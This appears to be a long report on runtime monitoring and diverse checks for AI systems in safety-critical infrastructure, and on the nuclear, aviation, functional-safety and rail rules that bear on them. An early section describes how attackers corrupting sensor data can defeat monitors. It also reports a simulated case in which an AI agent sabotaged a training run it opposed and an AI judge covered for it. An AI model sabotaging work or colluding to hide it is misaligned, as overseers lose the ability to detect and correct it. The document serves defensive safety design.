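It also depends on those sensors being right. Al-Eryani (2026), in *Runtime Assurance Under Measurement Attack*, studied monitors for AI that controls mobile phone networks, where an attacker can influence many of the measurements. He proved that, without measurement noise, a monitor can stay safe against q corrupted measurements only if removing any 2q measurements would still leave enough to determine the safety-relevant quantity. Otherwise, an attacker can make a safe situation and an unsafe one produce identical readings, and no monitor can distinguish them, however much computing power it has. For example, if one of two chlorine sensors is wrong, nobody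 can tell which to believe, but a third sensor would reveal the wrong one because the two correct sensors would agree.

A monitor can tolerate much more corrupted data if it has a few trustworthy sensors. In the network that Al-Eryani analysed, three measurements beyond the attacker's reach were enough to determine the state, so the monitor could tolerate the corruption of all six others. At the water plant, the monitor would therefore need its own chlorine sensor, with its own wiring.

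The monitor can itself be an AI system, but under TR 5469 the designer should then justify how independent it is, because two AI systems can fail in the same way. In a simulated case that DeBardeleben describes, an AI agent sabotaged a training run that it opposed, and an AI judge with the same objection declined to report it.

### Voting among three models

Voting keeps the plant running when one model fails. Three models from different suppliers each calculate a dose, and a short program sends the middle value to the pump. (Three models will rarely agree to the decimal place, so counting identical answers would not work.) A single wild dose cannot reach the pump, because the middle value lies between the other two. The result can be wrong only if at least two models are wrong. If each is wrong with probability p, then

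$$P(\text{at least two wrong}) = 3p^2(1-p) + p^3 = 3p^2 - 2p^3$$

The first term is the probability that exactly two models are wrong, which can happen in three ways, and the second is the probability that all three are wrong. If p is 1 in 1,000, the total is about 3 in a million. At one decision a minute, the three-model system would fail about once every 230 days, compared with about once every 17 hours for a single model.

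The formula assumes that the models fail independently and equally often, but this doesn't hold when some readings are hard for all of them. In the earlier example, where 1% of readings are hard and each model fails on a tenth of those, the vote fails on 2.8% of the hard readings, or about once every two and a half days. Voting is worse than using a single model whenever each model is wrong more than half the time. In a flood so unusual that each model is wrong 60% of the time, the vote is wrong 65% of the time.

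Voting catches a crash or a faulty update that affects one supplier's model, but it misses gaps that the models share. In the example with hard readings, two models that can each block the other would let through about a third as many errors, but the pump would need a fallback dose whenever they disagreed.

TR 5469 lists ways to make redundant AI components less alike, including separate teams, different labelling rules, different training data and different sensors. It also suggests using simulation to show that the components do not fail together.

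### An operator with separate instruments

A trained operator can draw a sample by hand, measure it with a battery-powered test kit and switch the pump to manual. She can also act on information that the plant's sensors don't provide, such as a smell of diesel or a phone call about a spill upstream. Of the four designs, only this one can detect that the target itself is wrong.

Her main limitation is speed. If she samples every four hours, the AI system makes 240 decisions between samples, and an underdose that starts just after one sample can last nearly four hours before the next.

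Separate instruments do not guarantee an independent judgement either. Ghanem points out that a person who reads the machine's output before forming a view is no longer independent of it. At the water plant, it would be better for the operator to measure the sample and write down the dose she would choose before looking at the AI system's dose.

The designs also differ in who runs them and what they still share with the AI system. The table assumes the utility builds each one without spending extra on separation.

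| Design | Who runs it | What it still shares with the AI system |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed limits | The utility's control engineers | The pump, the power supply and the engineers' idea of a safe dose; also the sensors, if the limits vary with conditions |
| Simpler controller | The control engineers, or a contractor with no tie to the AI supplier | The pump, power, plant network, sensors and target chlorine level |
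| Two out of three models | Three suppliers, with the utility in charge of the voting program | All sensors, the network, the specification, much of the training data and possibly the cloud provider |
| Operator | Staff on shift | The written target, the same managers and the same pressure to keep the plant running |

Some of these links are cheap to remove. A second sensor costs far less than a second AI system, and the fixed limits and the chemical formula can run on a controller inside the plant with no internet connection. Three models that run on one cloud company's computers are harder to separate. If the company has an outage, all three become unavailable together, so the voting program needs a fixed dose to use when it receives fewer than two answers.

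### When a check does more harm than good

Every check makes two kinds of error. *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (2026) defines the false-alarm risk as the probability of an alarm when the situation is safe, and the missed-detection risk as the probability of no alarm when it is unsafe. A more sensitive threshold lowers the missed-detection risk but raises the false-alarm risk.

Suppose the water plant's monitor checks the AI system's dosing once an hour, or 8,760 times a year, and the dosing is dangerous in four of those hours. The monitor detects 95% of the dangerous hours and gives a false alarm in 1% of the safe ones. Each alarm shuts down the plant. In a year, the plant would average 3.8 justified shutdowns (4 × 0.95) and 87.6 unjustified ones (8,756 × 0.01), so about 96% of shutdowns would be false alarms.

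Shutting down a water supply is itself dangerous, because pressure falls in the pipes, which can let dirty water in and leave fire hydrants dry. Suppose one shutdown in 20 hurts somebody, and half of the dangerous hours would have hurt somebody. The monitor would then make the town less safe, because it would cause 4.6 harmful events a year (91.4 × 0.05) and prevent only 1.9 (3.8 × 0.5).

More generally, let b be the share of hours that are dangerous, d the detection rate and f the false-alarm rate. Let h be the chance that an undetected dangerous hour hurts somebody, and s the chance that a shutdown does. The check prevents more harm than it causes if

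$$f < \frac{d\,b}{1-b} \times \frac{h-s}{s}$$

With the figures above, the false-alarm rate has to be below about 0.4%. If the AI system improves until it doses dangerously in only one hour a year, the limit falls to about 0.1%. The same check can therefore go from useful to harmful as the AI system improves.

The utility can also change what an alarm does. If the monitor hands control to the chemical formula instead of closing the plant, a false alarm wastes some chlorine and perhaps prompts complaints about taste. If one handover in 1,000 hurts somebody, the same monitor with a 1% false-alarm rate still prevents 1.9 harmful events a year but now causes only 0.09. It would prevent more harmful events than it causes up to a false-alarm rate of about 22%.

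If the plant has to shut down on an alarm, voting among sensors can help. With three sensors that each have the original error rates, and an alarm only when at least two detect a problem, the false-alarm rate would be 0.03% and the detection rate 99.3%. The monitor would prevent about six times as many harmful events as it caused. This again assumes that the sensors fail independently, but mud could clog all three at once.

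Error rates measured before installation may not hold afterwards. *RESCUE* (2026), a study of robot monitors, included one that was good at ranking failures and had a false-alarm target of 5%, but its actual rate averaged 26.5%. In the example, an hourly rate that high would mean that even handing over to the formula did more harm than good. A utility would need to measure false alarms at its own plant, across seasons, before giving a monitor control of the pump.

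### Can a simple check judge a complex decision?

A safety check only has to decide whether an AI system's action is safe, not whether it is the best choice, so a fixed limit or a short formula may be enough even when the AI system weighs hundreds of variables. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) calls this asymmetry fundamental to Simplex, in which the safe controller does not have to do everything the advanced one does, only keep the system safe or make it safe again. At the water plant, the monitor can check whether enough chlorine is leaving the tank without settling whether 2.7 or 2.9 milligrams was the better dose.

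The same approach can cover more complicated actions if a trusted calculation can predict their effects. In *GURU*, learned agents make proposals, conventional software such as a validated solver or a collision-avoidance algorithm provides the verified alternative, and a rules engine decides between them. A grid operator could similarly run each switching action an AI system proposes through a standard power-flow calculation and reject any that would overload a line.

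This approach works only where engineers can state the danger as a measurable boundary and have a safe action to fall back on. A water plant has both. A grid in an emergency may have no safe action, because refusing to cut off one district could black out the region. When an AI system gives advice in words, such as a diagnosis of a failing transformer, there may be no measurable quantity to limit. In these cases the critic is largely right. The operator has to rely on a person or another model with separate information, and both options have the weaknesses already described.

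### What happens when the checker fails

A checker can also break, and a limiter wired between the AI system and the pump can stop the dosing on its own. Silent failures are less serious than they sound, because they cause harm only if the AI system is wrong while the monitor is out of action. Suppose the monitor is out of action 1% of the time because staff discover faults only at a monthly test. If the AI system is dangerously wrong for four hours a year, the two failures will coincide about once in 25 years, provided they have no common cause. Without a monitor, all four hours would be unprotected every year. The larger risk is that the utility will drop other precautions because it has a monitor.

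*Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026) notes that monitors can also fail through stale data, wrong thresholds, service interruptions or too many alerts. It argues that designers must therefore specify what happens when a monitor fails, and that local protection must keep working when remote services do not. At the water plant, the monitor could send a signal every second to a relay beside the pump. If the signal stopped, the relay would switch control from the AI to the chemical formula, so the plant would keep dosing chlorine.

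Al-Eryani found that an attacker who can push the system to the trigger point controls the switch, however good the monitor is. The fallback therefore has to be safe to run for days, not just minutes. The operator also needs a manual control that works without the AI system or the monitor.

### What the functional safety standards ask for

Functional safety is the engineering discipline for equipment that must act correctly to prevent harm. Its general standard, IEC 61508, grades safety functions from integrity level 1 to level 4, the most demanding. The second edition, published on 30 April 2010, is in force (IEC, 2010). Voting on the third edition closed on 13 November 2026, but IEC's catalogue entry for *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2026) still lists it as in development. The 61508 Association expects it to be available in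 early 2027 (*Standards Development*).

As TR 5469 sets out, the 2010 edition's table for software architecture includes diverse monitors, which run either on the same computer as the function they watch or on a separate one. It also includes "functionally diverse redundancy", in which the systems follow different requirements specifications to guard against an error in a shared one. But these techniques are listed as alternatives to one another and to methods such as having a program check its own assumptions, so an engineer can comply without a diverse check, even at level 4.

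The standard also specifies how independent the people who assess a safety system must be. The assessor may have to be a separate person, a separate department or, at level 4, a separate organisation. These rules cover assessment, not daily operation, so an outside assessor could approve a monitor that the AI project's own staff run. IEC lists new requirements on levels of independence among the changes in the third edition.

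The 2010 edition is wary of AI. It advises against using AI to correct faults in safety software from level 2 upwards, an entry that was under review when TR 5469 came out. The third edition replaces this with a classification from TR 5469:

- **Class I.** Engineers can develop and review the AI technology with existing safety standards.
- **Class II.** Existing standards are not enough, but engineers can identify additional methods that fill the gap.
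- **Class III.** No known set of methods reduces the risk sufficiently.

In BSI's draft text of the same title, the first part of the new edition applies to class I software, and to class II software only together with ISO/IEC TS 22440, a separate AI specification. A deep learning model would normally be in class II or III.

How the AI system is used matters as much as its class. TR 5469's usage levels range from A1, where AI can make automated decisions inside a safety-related system, to D, where the AI is outside the safety function and separated well enough to have no effect on it. At level D, engineers can apply the existing standards whatever the class of AI, because conventional equipment provides the safety.

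Flehmig, Lundteigen and Yin (2026), in *Uncertainty-aware AI-enabled framework for predicting hydrogen dispersion in confined spaces*, designed a system of this kind for refuelling ships with hydrogen. After a leak, an AI system forecasts how the gas will spread, so operators can act early and avoid a costly emergency shutdown. A conventional logic controller triggers the shutdown when hydrogen reaches the concentration at which it can burn, regardless of the forecast. However, the AI system and the controller can read the same sensors, so a common-cause failure is still possible with separation at level D. Flehmig and colleagues tested the forecasts on an open dataset of hydrogen released in a channel, not on a ship.

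The chlorine controller is harder to classify. With a separate monitor and a conventional fallback, its supplier might claim level D. But one of TR 5469's examples of level C is an AI technique that changes how often a safety system has to act, and a dosing model that drifts towards the limit during every flood does that. A class III model has no accepted route to approval at level C, so whether the controller could be approved would depend largely on who classifies it.

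TR 5469 contains guidance but no requirements. The catalogue entry for ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2024) lists the 2024 edition as the latest. The TS 22440 series is meant to supply the requirements, but it is still in draft. Its first part will cover both AI within safety functions and non-AI functions that protect a system using AI, according to *Artificial intelligence*, a project entry from the German standards body DIN. The third part is a set of examples, listed as ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems*. Its comment period closed on 11 April 2026, and Flehmig and colleagues still described the series as a committee draft that October. Even after publication, such a standard binds a utility only where a law, licence or contract requires it.

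## What does nuclear law require, and would it cover AI?

Nuclear power plants are subject to binding rules on diversity. A reactor's protection system may go unused for years, and several identical channels could all fail at once when it is needed. In early 1969 this concern led the US Atomic Energy Commission to ask manufacturers to search their designs for such failures. Its successor as regulator, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), issues three kinds of text, in descending order of legal force: regulations, which bind the plants they cover; policy, which the commissioners adopt and the staff carry out; and guidance on how the staff should review applications.

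### Three binding regulations

The General Design Criteria date from 1971 and form an appendix to the NRC's reactor regulations. Criterion 22 covers the protection system, which detects a dangerous condition and shuts the reactor down or starts emergency cooling. Designers must use techniques such as functional diversity or diversity in components and principles of operation "to the extent practical to prevent loss of the protection function". For example, one channel might measure pressure and another temperature, so that the same accident would trigger a shutdown by two routes. The phrase "to the extent practical" is open to interpretation, and the criterion sets no minimum amount of diversity.

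Criterion 26 has no such qualification: "Two independent reactivity control systems of different design principles shall be provided." Reactivity control means speeding up or slowing down the chain reaction. One system must use control rods, and in many reactors the other changes the amount of neutron-absorbing boron in the cooling water. The criterion concerns these physical methods and does not mention the software that commands them.

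The third regulation, 10 CFR 50.62, dates from 1984 and deals with a reactor that fails to shut down when it should. Every pressurised water reactor must have equipment, diverse from and independent of the normal shutdown system, that automatically starts the backup water supply to the steam generators and stops the turbine. Some designs also need a second, diverse way to cut power to the control rods, and boiling water reactors need a diverse way to insert them. But the diversity and independence requirements apply only from the sensor output onwards, so the backup and the shutdown system can share sensors. An equivalent rule at the water plant would allow a backup that read the same mud-clogged probe as the AI system.

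### When must a plant have a diverse backup?

These regulations give little detail about computers. The commissioners adopted a policy on digital systems in 1993 and revised it in May 2023. The staff apply the revised version through Branch Technical Position 7-19, the NRC's *Guidance for Evaluation of Defense in Depth and Diversity* (2024). Applicants need not follow the guidance, but those who depart from it have to explain how their alternative satisfies the regulations.

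Suppose the owner of a reactor wants to put a learned model in each of the protection system's four channels, and all four models are copies. The policy has four points:

1. The owner must assess whether the plant has enough defence in depth (successive layers of protection) and diversity to cope with a common-cause failure in the new system. The assessment should be as thorough as the system's importance to risk demands.
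2. The owner must analyse each such failure, using realistic assumptions, a risk calculation or both. With realistic assumptions, the analysis covers every event in the plant's accident analysis. The owner would suppose, for instance, that a pump stops and all four models fail to react.
3. The owner must show that the failure can be reasonably prevented or mitigated, or that it is not risk significant.
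4. The control room must have displays and manual controls that are independent of the new system and diverse from it, so that operators can start the most critical safety functions themselves. The owner may propose something else if the plant's design offers a comparable level of safety.

The third point determines whether the plant needs a diverse backup. Under the policy, "a diverse means must be provided" if the failure is risk significant and the owner has not demonstrated that other measures deal with it. An owner can therefore avoid a diverse backup by showing that the failure adds little risk, or that some other technique prevents or mitigates it. One technique the industry suggested is a watchdog, a simple device that puts the equipment in its safe state when the software stops responding. A watchdog would not detect four models that were running normally and giving the same wrong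 answer.

If a backup is necessary, it can be automatic or manual, and it can perform a different function that has the same protective effect. It can also be equipment the plant already has, such as the equipment that 10 CFR 50.62 requires. The owner must document why the backup is unlikely to suffer the same failure as the main system. The owner would struggle to show this for an AI model from a second supplier, because separately built models often make the same mistakes.

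The risk calculation can settle the matter. Let f be the number of times a year that the plant needs the protection function, c the chance that a common-cause failure disables it, and b the chance that all the other defences fail too. The added risk of damage to the reactor core is then

$$\Delta = f \times c \times b$$

Suppose the plant needs the function once in 1,000 years, and the other defences fail one time in 100. If the analyst assumes that the common-cause failure is certain, c is 1 and the added risk is 1 in 100,000 a year. NRC guidance generally treats an increase below 1 in a million a year as very small, and this increase is ten times that threshold. If the analyst instead sets c at 1 in 1,000, the added risk falls to 1 in 100 million a year, which is too small to justify a diverse backup.

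The industry complained that the NRC's draft guidance pushed applicants towards setting c at 1 or close to it. In *Response to Public Comments on Draft Standard Review Plan*, the NRC staff replied that experience with digital systems was too limited to support a confident estimate, though a reviewer could accept a cautious value below 1 if the applicant justified it. The staff's concern applies more strongly to a learned model, because there is less operating experience with such models in reactors than with ordinary software.

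### How the 1993 policy was loosened

Under the 1993 policy, if a common-cause failure could disable a safety function, the applicant had to provide a diverse means of performing that function or a different one. In August 2022 the staff asked the commissioners to allow risk-informed approaches, including the option of leaving out diverse automatic equipment. The commissioners approved the change, with edits, on 25 May 2023 and told the staff to apply the new policy whichever licensing route an applicant used.

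The industry had argued for more freedom of this kind. In *Guidance for Addressing Common Cause Failure* (2023), its US trade association, the Nuclear Energy Institute (NEI), accepts that diversity is useful but argues that diverse control systems address only some causes of common failure. NEI says they also make a plant more complex, cost money to run and maintain, and divert resources from work that matters more for safety. It points out that the average calculated frequency of core damage at US plants fell about tenfold between 1992 and 2020, and credits risk-informed regulation.

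The point about complexity is serious because a backup that starts when nothing is wrong can upset a reactor. Under NRC guidance, reviewers look for such spurious actions. The tenfold fall is weaker evidence for having fewer diverse systems, because the stricter 1993 policy was in force for nearly all of those years.

NEI objected to a line in the draft that called for independent confirmation that an applicant's hazard analysis was correct and complete. It considered independence unnecessary for that task and said it was unclear who would confirm the analysis. The staff answered that plants need defence in depth and diversity because nobody can ensure that a design is completely free of common-cause failures. An applicant who wants less of either must therefore give good reasons for confidence in the design. The staff reworded the line for clarity.

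Diversity also has an advantage under the new policy, because an applicant who relies on another technique must show that it is adequate, with more technical justification the greater the risk. For many owners, a simple hardwired backup may still be the easiest option to get approved.

How much diversity is enough remains a matter of judgement. A consultant asked for a definition of "adequate diversity" in an earlier revision, but the NRC staff declined. Their *Analysis of Public Comments on Branch Technical Position 7-19* explains that acceptance criteria give reviewers and designers more flexibility than a definition would.

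### Do these texts still stand?

In May 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14300, which directs the NRC to carry out a "wholesale revision" of its regulations and guidance. The proposal that matters most for diversity is the NRC's *Modernizing Reactor Licensing, Safety Oversight, and Siting Practices*. According to Nuclear News' *A closer look at the NRC’s reactor licensing revamp* (2026), the NRC published it on 16 July 2026 and took comments until 31 August.

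The proposal would explicitly allow applicants to deviate from the General Design Criteria without an exemption. At present, an applicant who cannot meet Criterion 22 or 26 has to ask the NRC for an exemption and justify it. The criteria would become more like defaults, which an applicant could replace with risk-informed alternatives. The NRC's summary of the main provisions includes no change to 10 CFR 50.62.

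The proposal was not yet final in late October, so the three binding regulations still stood. *Rule to Streamline Licensing for Reactor Designs OK'd* (gHale, 2026) describes a different rule, about the use of government test data, as the first major change to reactor regulations that the NRC had finalised under the order. A second large proposal had come out in September. The changes listed in *Nuclear Reactor Regulation Overhaul Proposed* (gHale, 2026) do not mention diversity, but one would update how the NRC imposes new requirements on existing plants, which could affect any later attempt to add a rule about AI.

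The July proposal also covers 10 CFR 50.59, which lets an owner change a plant without prior NRC approval if the change meets certain criteria. The proposal would let the owner use numerical risk results to show that a change causes no more than a minimal increase in accidents or malfunctions. This fits poorly with the staff's earlier view that nobody can yet confidently quantify common-cause failures in digital systems. The NRC asked for comments on whether this approach would work at plants with digital systems.

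Guidance is moving in the same direction. The NRC's *RIS 2002-22 Supplement 1* (2018) explains how owners can assess digital changes under 50.59, but states that it is "not directed toward" replacing the reactor protection system. In November 2026 the NRC proposed to remove such language. According to Headwaters Wire's *NRC seeks comment on draft revisions to digital upgrade licensing guidance* (2026), the agency said the wording "gave a mistaken impression" that the guidance restricted such replacements. The legal test in 50.59 would stay the same, but more owners might replace a protection system without the NRC examining its diversity first.

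New reactors can also use Part 53, a separate framework that the NRC (2026) published on 30 March 2026. It relies more on the safety analysis of the particular plant than on fixed criteria written for water-cooled reactors. The four-point policy still applies under Part 53, because the commissioners did not limit it to one framework, but a policy has less force than a regulation.

One proposed change would update a standard rather than loosen a requirement. PRIA's *NRC Seeks to Incorporate Latest IEEE Safety Standards for Nukes* (2025) reports that in December 2025 the NRC proposed to adopt the 2018 edition of IEEE 603, the engineering standard for nuclear safety systems. The current guidance refers to the 1991 edition.

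### Would the rules cover an AI system?

The three regulations apply to functions, whatever technology performs them. The guidance's definition of software includes firmware and any logic that engineers produce with software-based tools, which is broad enough to include a trained neural network. The guidance also treats emergent behaviour and identical copies of software in redundant channels as signs that a system may be vulnerable to common-cause failure.

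It is less clear whether a gap in training data counts as a "latent design defect", the kind of fault the guidance addresses. The code can work as its programmers intended while the model gives a dangerous answer to an unfamiliar reading. Such a gap seems to fit the broad definition, but an applicant could dispute that, and adding a sentence to the guidance would settle the point.

Coverage depends mostly on where the AI system is in the plant. If it is inside the protection system, all the requirements would apply. Criterion 22 would call for diversity where practical, 10 CFR 50.62 would require a diverse backup to the shutdown system, and the owner would have to work through the four points in detail.

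An AI system that adjusts the reactor's power in normal operation is closer to the chlorine controller. Criterion 22 does not apply to it directly, but Criterion 25 requires the protection system to keep the fuel within its limits after any single malfunction of the reactivity controls. Criterion 24 limits the connections between the control and protection systems. The protection system is therefore a compulsory runtime check on the AI controller. Neither criterion expressly requires the controller and the protection system to use different designs, although connecting a learned controller to a learned protection system would raise obvious questions.

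The four-point policy can also apply to such a controller. The guidance sorts systems into three levels of safety significance. A controller belongs in at least the middle level if it can directly change the reactor's power and its failure could start an accident. NEI wanted to limit the guidance to safety-related systems, which would have excluded many AI controllers. The staff refused because the policy refers to "digital I&C systems" (instrumentation and control) in general.

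AI that only gives advice is largely outside these rules. A model that predicts when a pump needs maintenance would usually be at the lowest level, where a short analysis of what happens if it fails can replace the full assessment. A language model that answers operators' questions may not count as an instrumentation and control system. If its advice leads an operator to take the wrong action, the protection system may still prevent an accident, but no diversity rule applies to the advice.

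The NRC's statements on AI do not fill these gaps. Its AI strategic plan for 2023 to 2027 describes levels of autonomy, from AI that offers insights to people up to AI that operates without them. In September 2024 the NRC and its counterparts in Canada and the United Kingdom published *Considerations for Developing Artificial Intelligence Systems in Nuclear Applications*, which recommends that developers consider both how much autonomy an AI system has and how serious its failure would be. Both documents are useful for deciding how closely to examine a system, but neither requires one AI system to be checked by a different one.

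### Independent people and diverse equipment

None of the rules on diverse equipment specifies who should run the backup. The same utility usually operates both the protection system and the backup, with the same managers and budget. The NRC's engineers call two systems independent when a fault in one cannot spread to the other, which is a narrower sense of independence than IEEE 1012's.

Separate quality assurance rules, in Appendix B to the reactor regulations, require someone other than the original designers to verify a safety-related design, but the verifiers "may be from the same organization". Quality assurance staff must also have enough authority, and enough independence from cost and schedule, to raise safety problems. These rules give checkers some managerial independence inside the company but do not require them to use a different method from the designers.

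Reviewers independent of the owner examine the most important applications. NRC staff review any change that needs a licence amendment, and the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, an independent body of experts set up under the Atomic Energy Act, advises the commissioners. The committee also comments on rules, as in its 2026 letter to the NRC's chairman, *Proposed Rulemaking on Modernizing Reactor Licensing, Safety Oversight, and Siting Practices*. These reviewers do not provide a diverse check that runs while the reactor is operating.

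This layer is changing as well. Newsroom America's *NRC Streamlines Advisory Committee Role to Speed Advanced Nuclear Licensing* (2026) reports that a November rule focuses the committee on safety-significant issues, including "truly novel or noteworthy" reactor technologies. The first AI protection system would probably qualify for the committee's review, but later ones might not if they no longer count as novel. The July proposal would also offer a voluntary alternative to Appendix B, with less NRC oversight of some suppliers.

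### The international standard, Finland and the United Kingdom

The International Atomic Energy Agency's (IAEA) 2016 design requirements, SSR-2/1 (Rev. 1), combine the two kinds of check for computer-based equipment in systems important to safety. Experts independent of the design team and the supplier must assess the equipment. If an essential safety function depends on the equipment and nobody can demonstrate its high reliability with confidence, the plant must have a diverse means of performing that function.

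That second condition would probably apply to most learned models today, so the standard would require an AI protection system to have both an outside assessment and a diverse backup. But the assessors do not operate the backup, and IAEA standards bind a national operator only if its country adopts them. NRC staff describe their guidance as consistent with a different international document, a common position on software failures that regulators from several countries agreed on in 2013.

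Finland and the United Kingdom were stricter than current US policy when they reviewed the EPR, a French-designed reactor with largely computerised controls. At Olkiluoto 3, the Finnish regulator, STUK, required a hardwired backup for the digital protection system. In the United Kingdom, regulators raised concerns about the original design, and the designers then added a safety system that does not use computers. Neither country accepted a calculation that the computers were unlikely to fail as a reason to go without a backup. These were decisions about particular plants, not general rules about AI.

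In Britain, the Office for Nuclear Regulation's assessment principles call for evidence that the developers of a computer-based safety system worked to a high standard and that people independent of the supplier have examined the finished product. The independent examination is meant to give confidence that does not rest on the developers' own work. The principles guide inspectors, while the legal duties come from the site licence and the general obligation to reduce risks so far as is reasonably practicable. The regulator could therefore insist on a diverse check for an AI system at a particular site without new law, but the operator could argue that the cost was out of proportion to the benefit.

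### The nuclear rules against the four conditions

The table compares the main texts with the four conditions of a full mandate.

| Text | Legally binding | Covers AI | Independent check | Diverse check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Criterion 22 | Yes | In the protection system | Equipment only | To the extent practical |
| Criterion 26 | Yes | In reactivity control | Equipment only | Yes, in physical method |
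| 10 CFR 50.62 | Yes | In the shutdown system or its backup | Equipment only, after the sensors | Yes, after the sensors |
| Four-point policy | No, but staff apply it | In digital control systems, according to their significance | Equipment only | If the failure is risk significant and other measures are inadequate |
| Appendix B | Yes | In safety-related designs | Different people, possibly colleagues | No |
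| IAEA SSR-2/1 | Only if a country adopts it | In computer-based safety equipment | Outside experts assess it | If high reliability cannot be shown |

10 CFR 50.62 comes closest to a full mandate. It is binding, it would apply to an AI shutdown system, and it requires a diverse backup with no exception for low risk. It fails the third condition because it lets one company own, manage and pay for both systems. Criteria 22 and 26 fail for the same reason, and all three are partial mandates.

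The four-point policy is not a mandate on its own, but it can lead to one for an individual plant. If the NRC approves a protection system on the understanding that it has a diverse backup, the backup becomes part of the plant's licensing basis. To remove it later, the owner must either show under 10 CFR 50.59 that the change needs no approval or get the NRC's permission.

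## What do aviation, rail, machinery and voting rules require?

Safety laws outside the nuclear industry seldom mention diversity, but several require a second check in another form. Aircraft makers must ensure that no single failure can cause a catastrophe, and EU railways must obtain an independent opinion on significant changes. From January 2027, makers of some safety devices that use machine learning must submit them to an outside examiner before selling them in the EU. In some American states, election officials must compare computer counts with paper ballots.

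### Aviation: no catastrophe from a single failure

The American rule for large passenger aircraft is 14 CFR 25.1309. The Federal Aviation Administration's *System Safety Assessments* (2024) rewrote it, effective 26 September 2024. A failure condition is catastrophic if it would kill several people, usually with the loss of the aircraft. Each such condition must be "extremely improbable", meaning that it is not expected to occur during the combined working lives of all aircraft of that type. It also must not result from a single failure, however unlikely.

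The European counterpart, CS-25.1309, contains the same two requirements. It is a certification specification of the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA), and it becomes binding only when EASA includes it in the certification basis for a particular aircraft. The maker must then meet it or show an equivalent level of safety.

Regulators usually take "extremely improbable" to mean about once in a billion flight hours. Suppose a flight computer fails dangerously once in 100,000 hours. Two computers that fail independently would both fail in the same hour once in 10 billion hours, which meets the target. But if a tenth of the failures have a shared cause, then under the beta-factor model both computers fail together about once in a million hours, which is 1,000 times too often. Under EASA's guidance, a set of failures counts as one failure unless it can be shown that they are independent,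 so a manufacturer that uses identical computers has to show this before counting their failures separately.

Many aircraft makers respond with dissimilar computers. The Airbus A320 has two kinds of flight-control computer, from different suppliers, with different processors and separately written software. The Boeing 777 has three main flight computers, each with three processors of different makes, but its engineers wrote the control program once and compiled it with a different compiler for each make. Regulators certified both aircraft, although a mistake in the 777's program could affect all nine of its processors.

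The 777 could comply with 25.1309 because the rule does not mention dissimilarity, which is only one means of compliance. Aviation guidance treats a design mistake as an "error" rather than a failure, and makers control errors mainly with a strict, documented development process. If that process is strict enough, it can replace a second design. This is harder for a learned model, because the usual process traces each piece of code to a written requirement, and no requirement corresponds to an individual weight in a neural network. The FAA's *AC 25.1309-1B*, the American guidance on the rule, sets out the classes of failure and their probability terms, but it is not a regulation.

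The safeguards required depend heavily on whether the maker classifies a failure as catastrophic. On the Boeing 737 MAX, software called MCAS could push the nose down based on a single sensor's reading. The rules allowed this because Boeing had not classified a false activation as catastrophic. Two of the aircraft crashed, in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people.

The 2024 text is stricter than most safety law about checks that break without anyone noticing. Where a catastrophe would take two failures, and either could stay hidden for more than one flight, the applicant must show that:

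- adding more fault tolerance is impractical;
- once a hidden failure has occurred, the average probability of the catastrophe is "remote";
- the probabilities of the hidden failures that could combine with each active failure add up to no more than 1 in 1,000.

The water plant's monitor, which was out of action 1% of the time because staff tested it only monthly, would exceed that last limit tenfold. The applicant must also write the necessary inspections into the aircraft's compulsory maintenance programme.

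The same maker designs both computers and the same airline operates them, so the second computer is not managerially or financially independent. The regulator reviews the design before approving it, though the FAA delegates part of that work to authorised employees of the maker.

### What EASA and the FAA propose for learned components

In November 2025 EASA published NPA 2025-07, a non-binding proposal with detailed specifications for trustworthy AI. According to Aviación al Día's *EASA publishes its first regulatory proposal on artificial intelligence in aviation* (2025), the consultation was to last three months, and a second proposal was due in 2026. EASA wrote the specifications in response to the EU AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems, and hopes to extend them to other parts of aviation later.

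EASA's earlier technical work gives a better idea of the monitoring it has in mind. In its 2024 concept paper on machine learning, EASA asks applicants to monitor whether a model's inputs stay within the conditions it was designed for, and to consider a further layer of protection where they cannot fully explain or assure the model. *CoDANN II*, a joint report by EASA and the company Daedalean, examines runtime monitoring for a neural network that looks for other aircraft, and ways to detect inputs unlike the training data.

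A monitor of this kind at the water plant would detect that the floodwater was muddier than anything in the ten years of records. It would be less useful for catching errors on familiar readings. It could also be a learned model built from the same data as the dosing system, so it isn't necessarily diverse.

The EU strengthened the legal basis for such rules in July 2026. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* requires the European Commission to take the AI Act's high-risk requirements into account when it writes several more kinds of aviation rules about AI safety components. The Commission could require a dissimilar monitor in these rules, but it does not have to.

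The FAA's 2024 roadmap for AI safety assurance distinguishes learned AI, which stays fixed after training, from learning AI, which keeps changing in use. The FAA can assess a fixed model before each release, but a changing one needs continuing assurance during operation. The roadmap is a strategy and creates no duties, but the FAA can already impose special conditions on a single aircraft design with novel or unusual features. If a maker applied to use a learned model to operate the flight controls, the FAA could impose a special condition requiring a dissimilar backup for that aircraft.

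### Rail: an independent opinion on significant changes

The aviation rule sets a target for the equipment, while the EU's common safety method for railways, set out in *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) No 402/2013* (2013), requires a review. When an organisation makes a significant change to the railway, an assessment body must independently examine how the organisation applied the prescribed risk management process and whether the results are suitable. The regulation is binding in the EU, and the United Kingdom kept a version of it after leaving.

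The organisation that proposes the change uses expert judgement to decide whether the change is significant. It has to consider how bad the consequences of a credible failure would be, how novel and complex the change is, how hard it is to monitor and to reverse, and what it adds to earlier changes that nobody judged significant. If the change affects safety but is not significant, the European Commission expects the proposer to apply its own safety method, without the independent assessment.

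The regulation does not mention AI, so a railway has to apply these criteria case by case. A learned model that controls a train's brakes would almost certainly count as significant, because its failure could kill many people and the technology is new to braking. The classification is less clear for a model that predicts which track points need maintenance. Staff can overrule it, and the railway can go back to fixed inspection dates, but a missed fault could still derail a train. The novelty criterion covers what is new to the organisation as well as to the industry, so a model that is new to one railway can count as novel even if another railway already uses it.

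The criterion about earlier changes matters most for AI that takes on more work over time. Suppose a model begins by suggesting repairs, then schedules them, and later cancels routine inspections it classifies as unnecessary. Each step might look minor, the pattern DeBardeleben warned about, but the railway is supposed to judge them together. This safeguard has a weakness, because the people who want the change also make the judgement.

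The assessment body must be independent of the design, operation and maintenance of whatever it assesses. However, the regulation allows the body to be internal, so the assessors can work for the railway itself. The proposer also decides what to do with the body's report, and may reject a conclusion if it documents its reasons.

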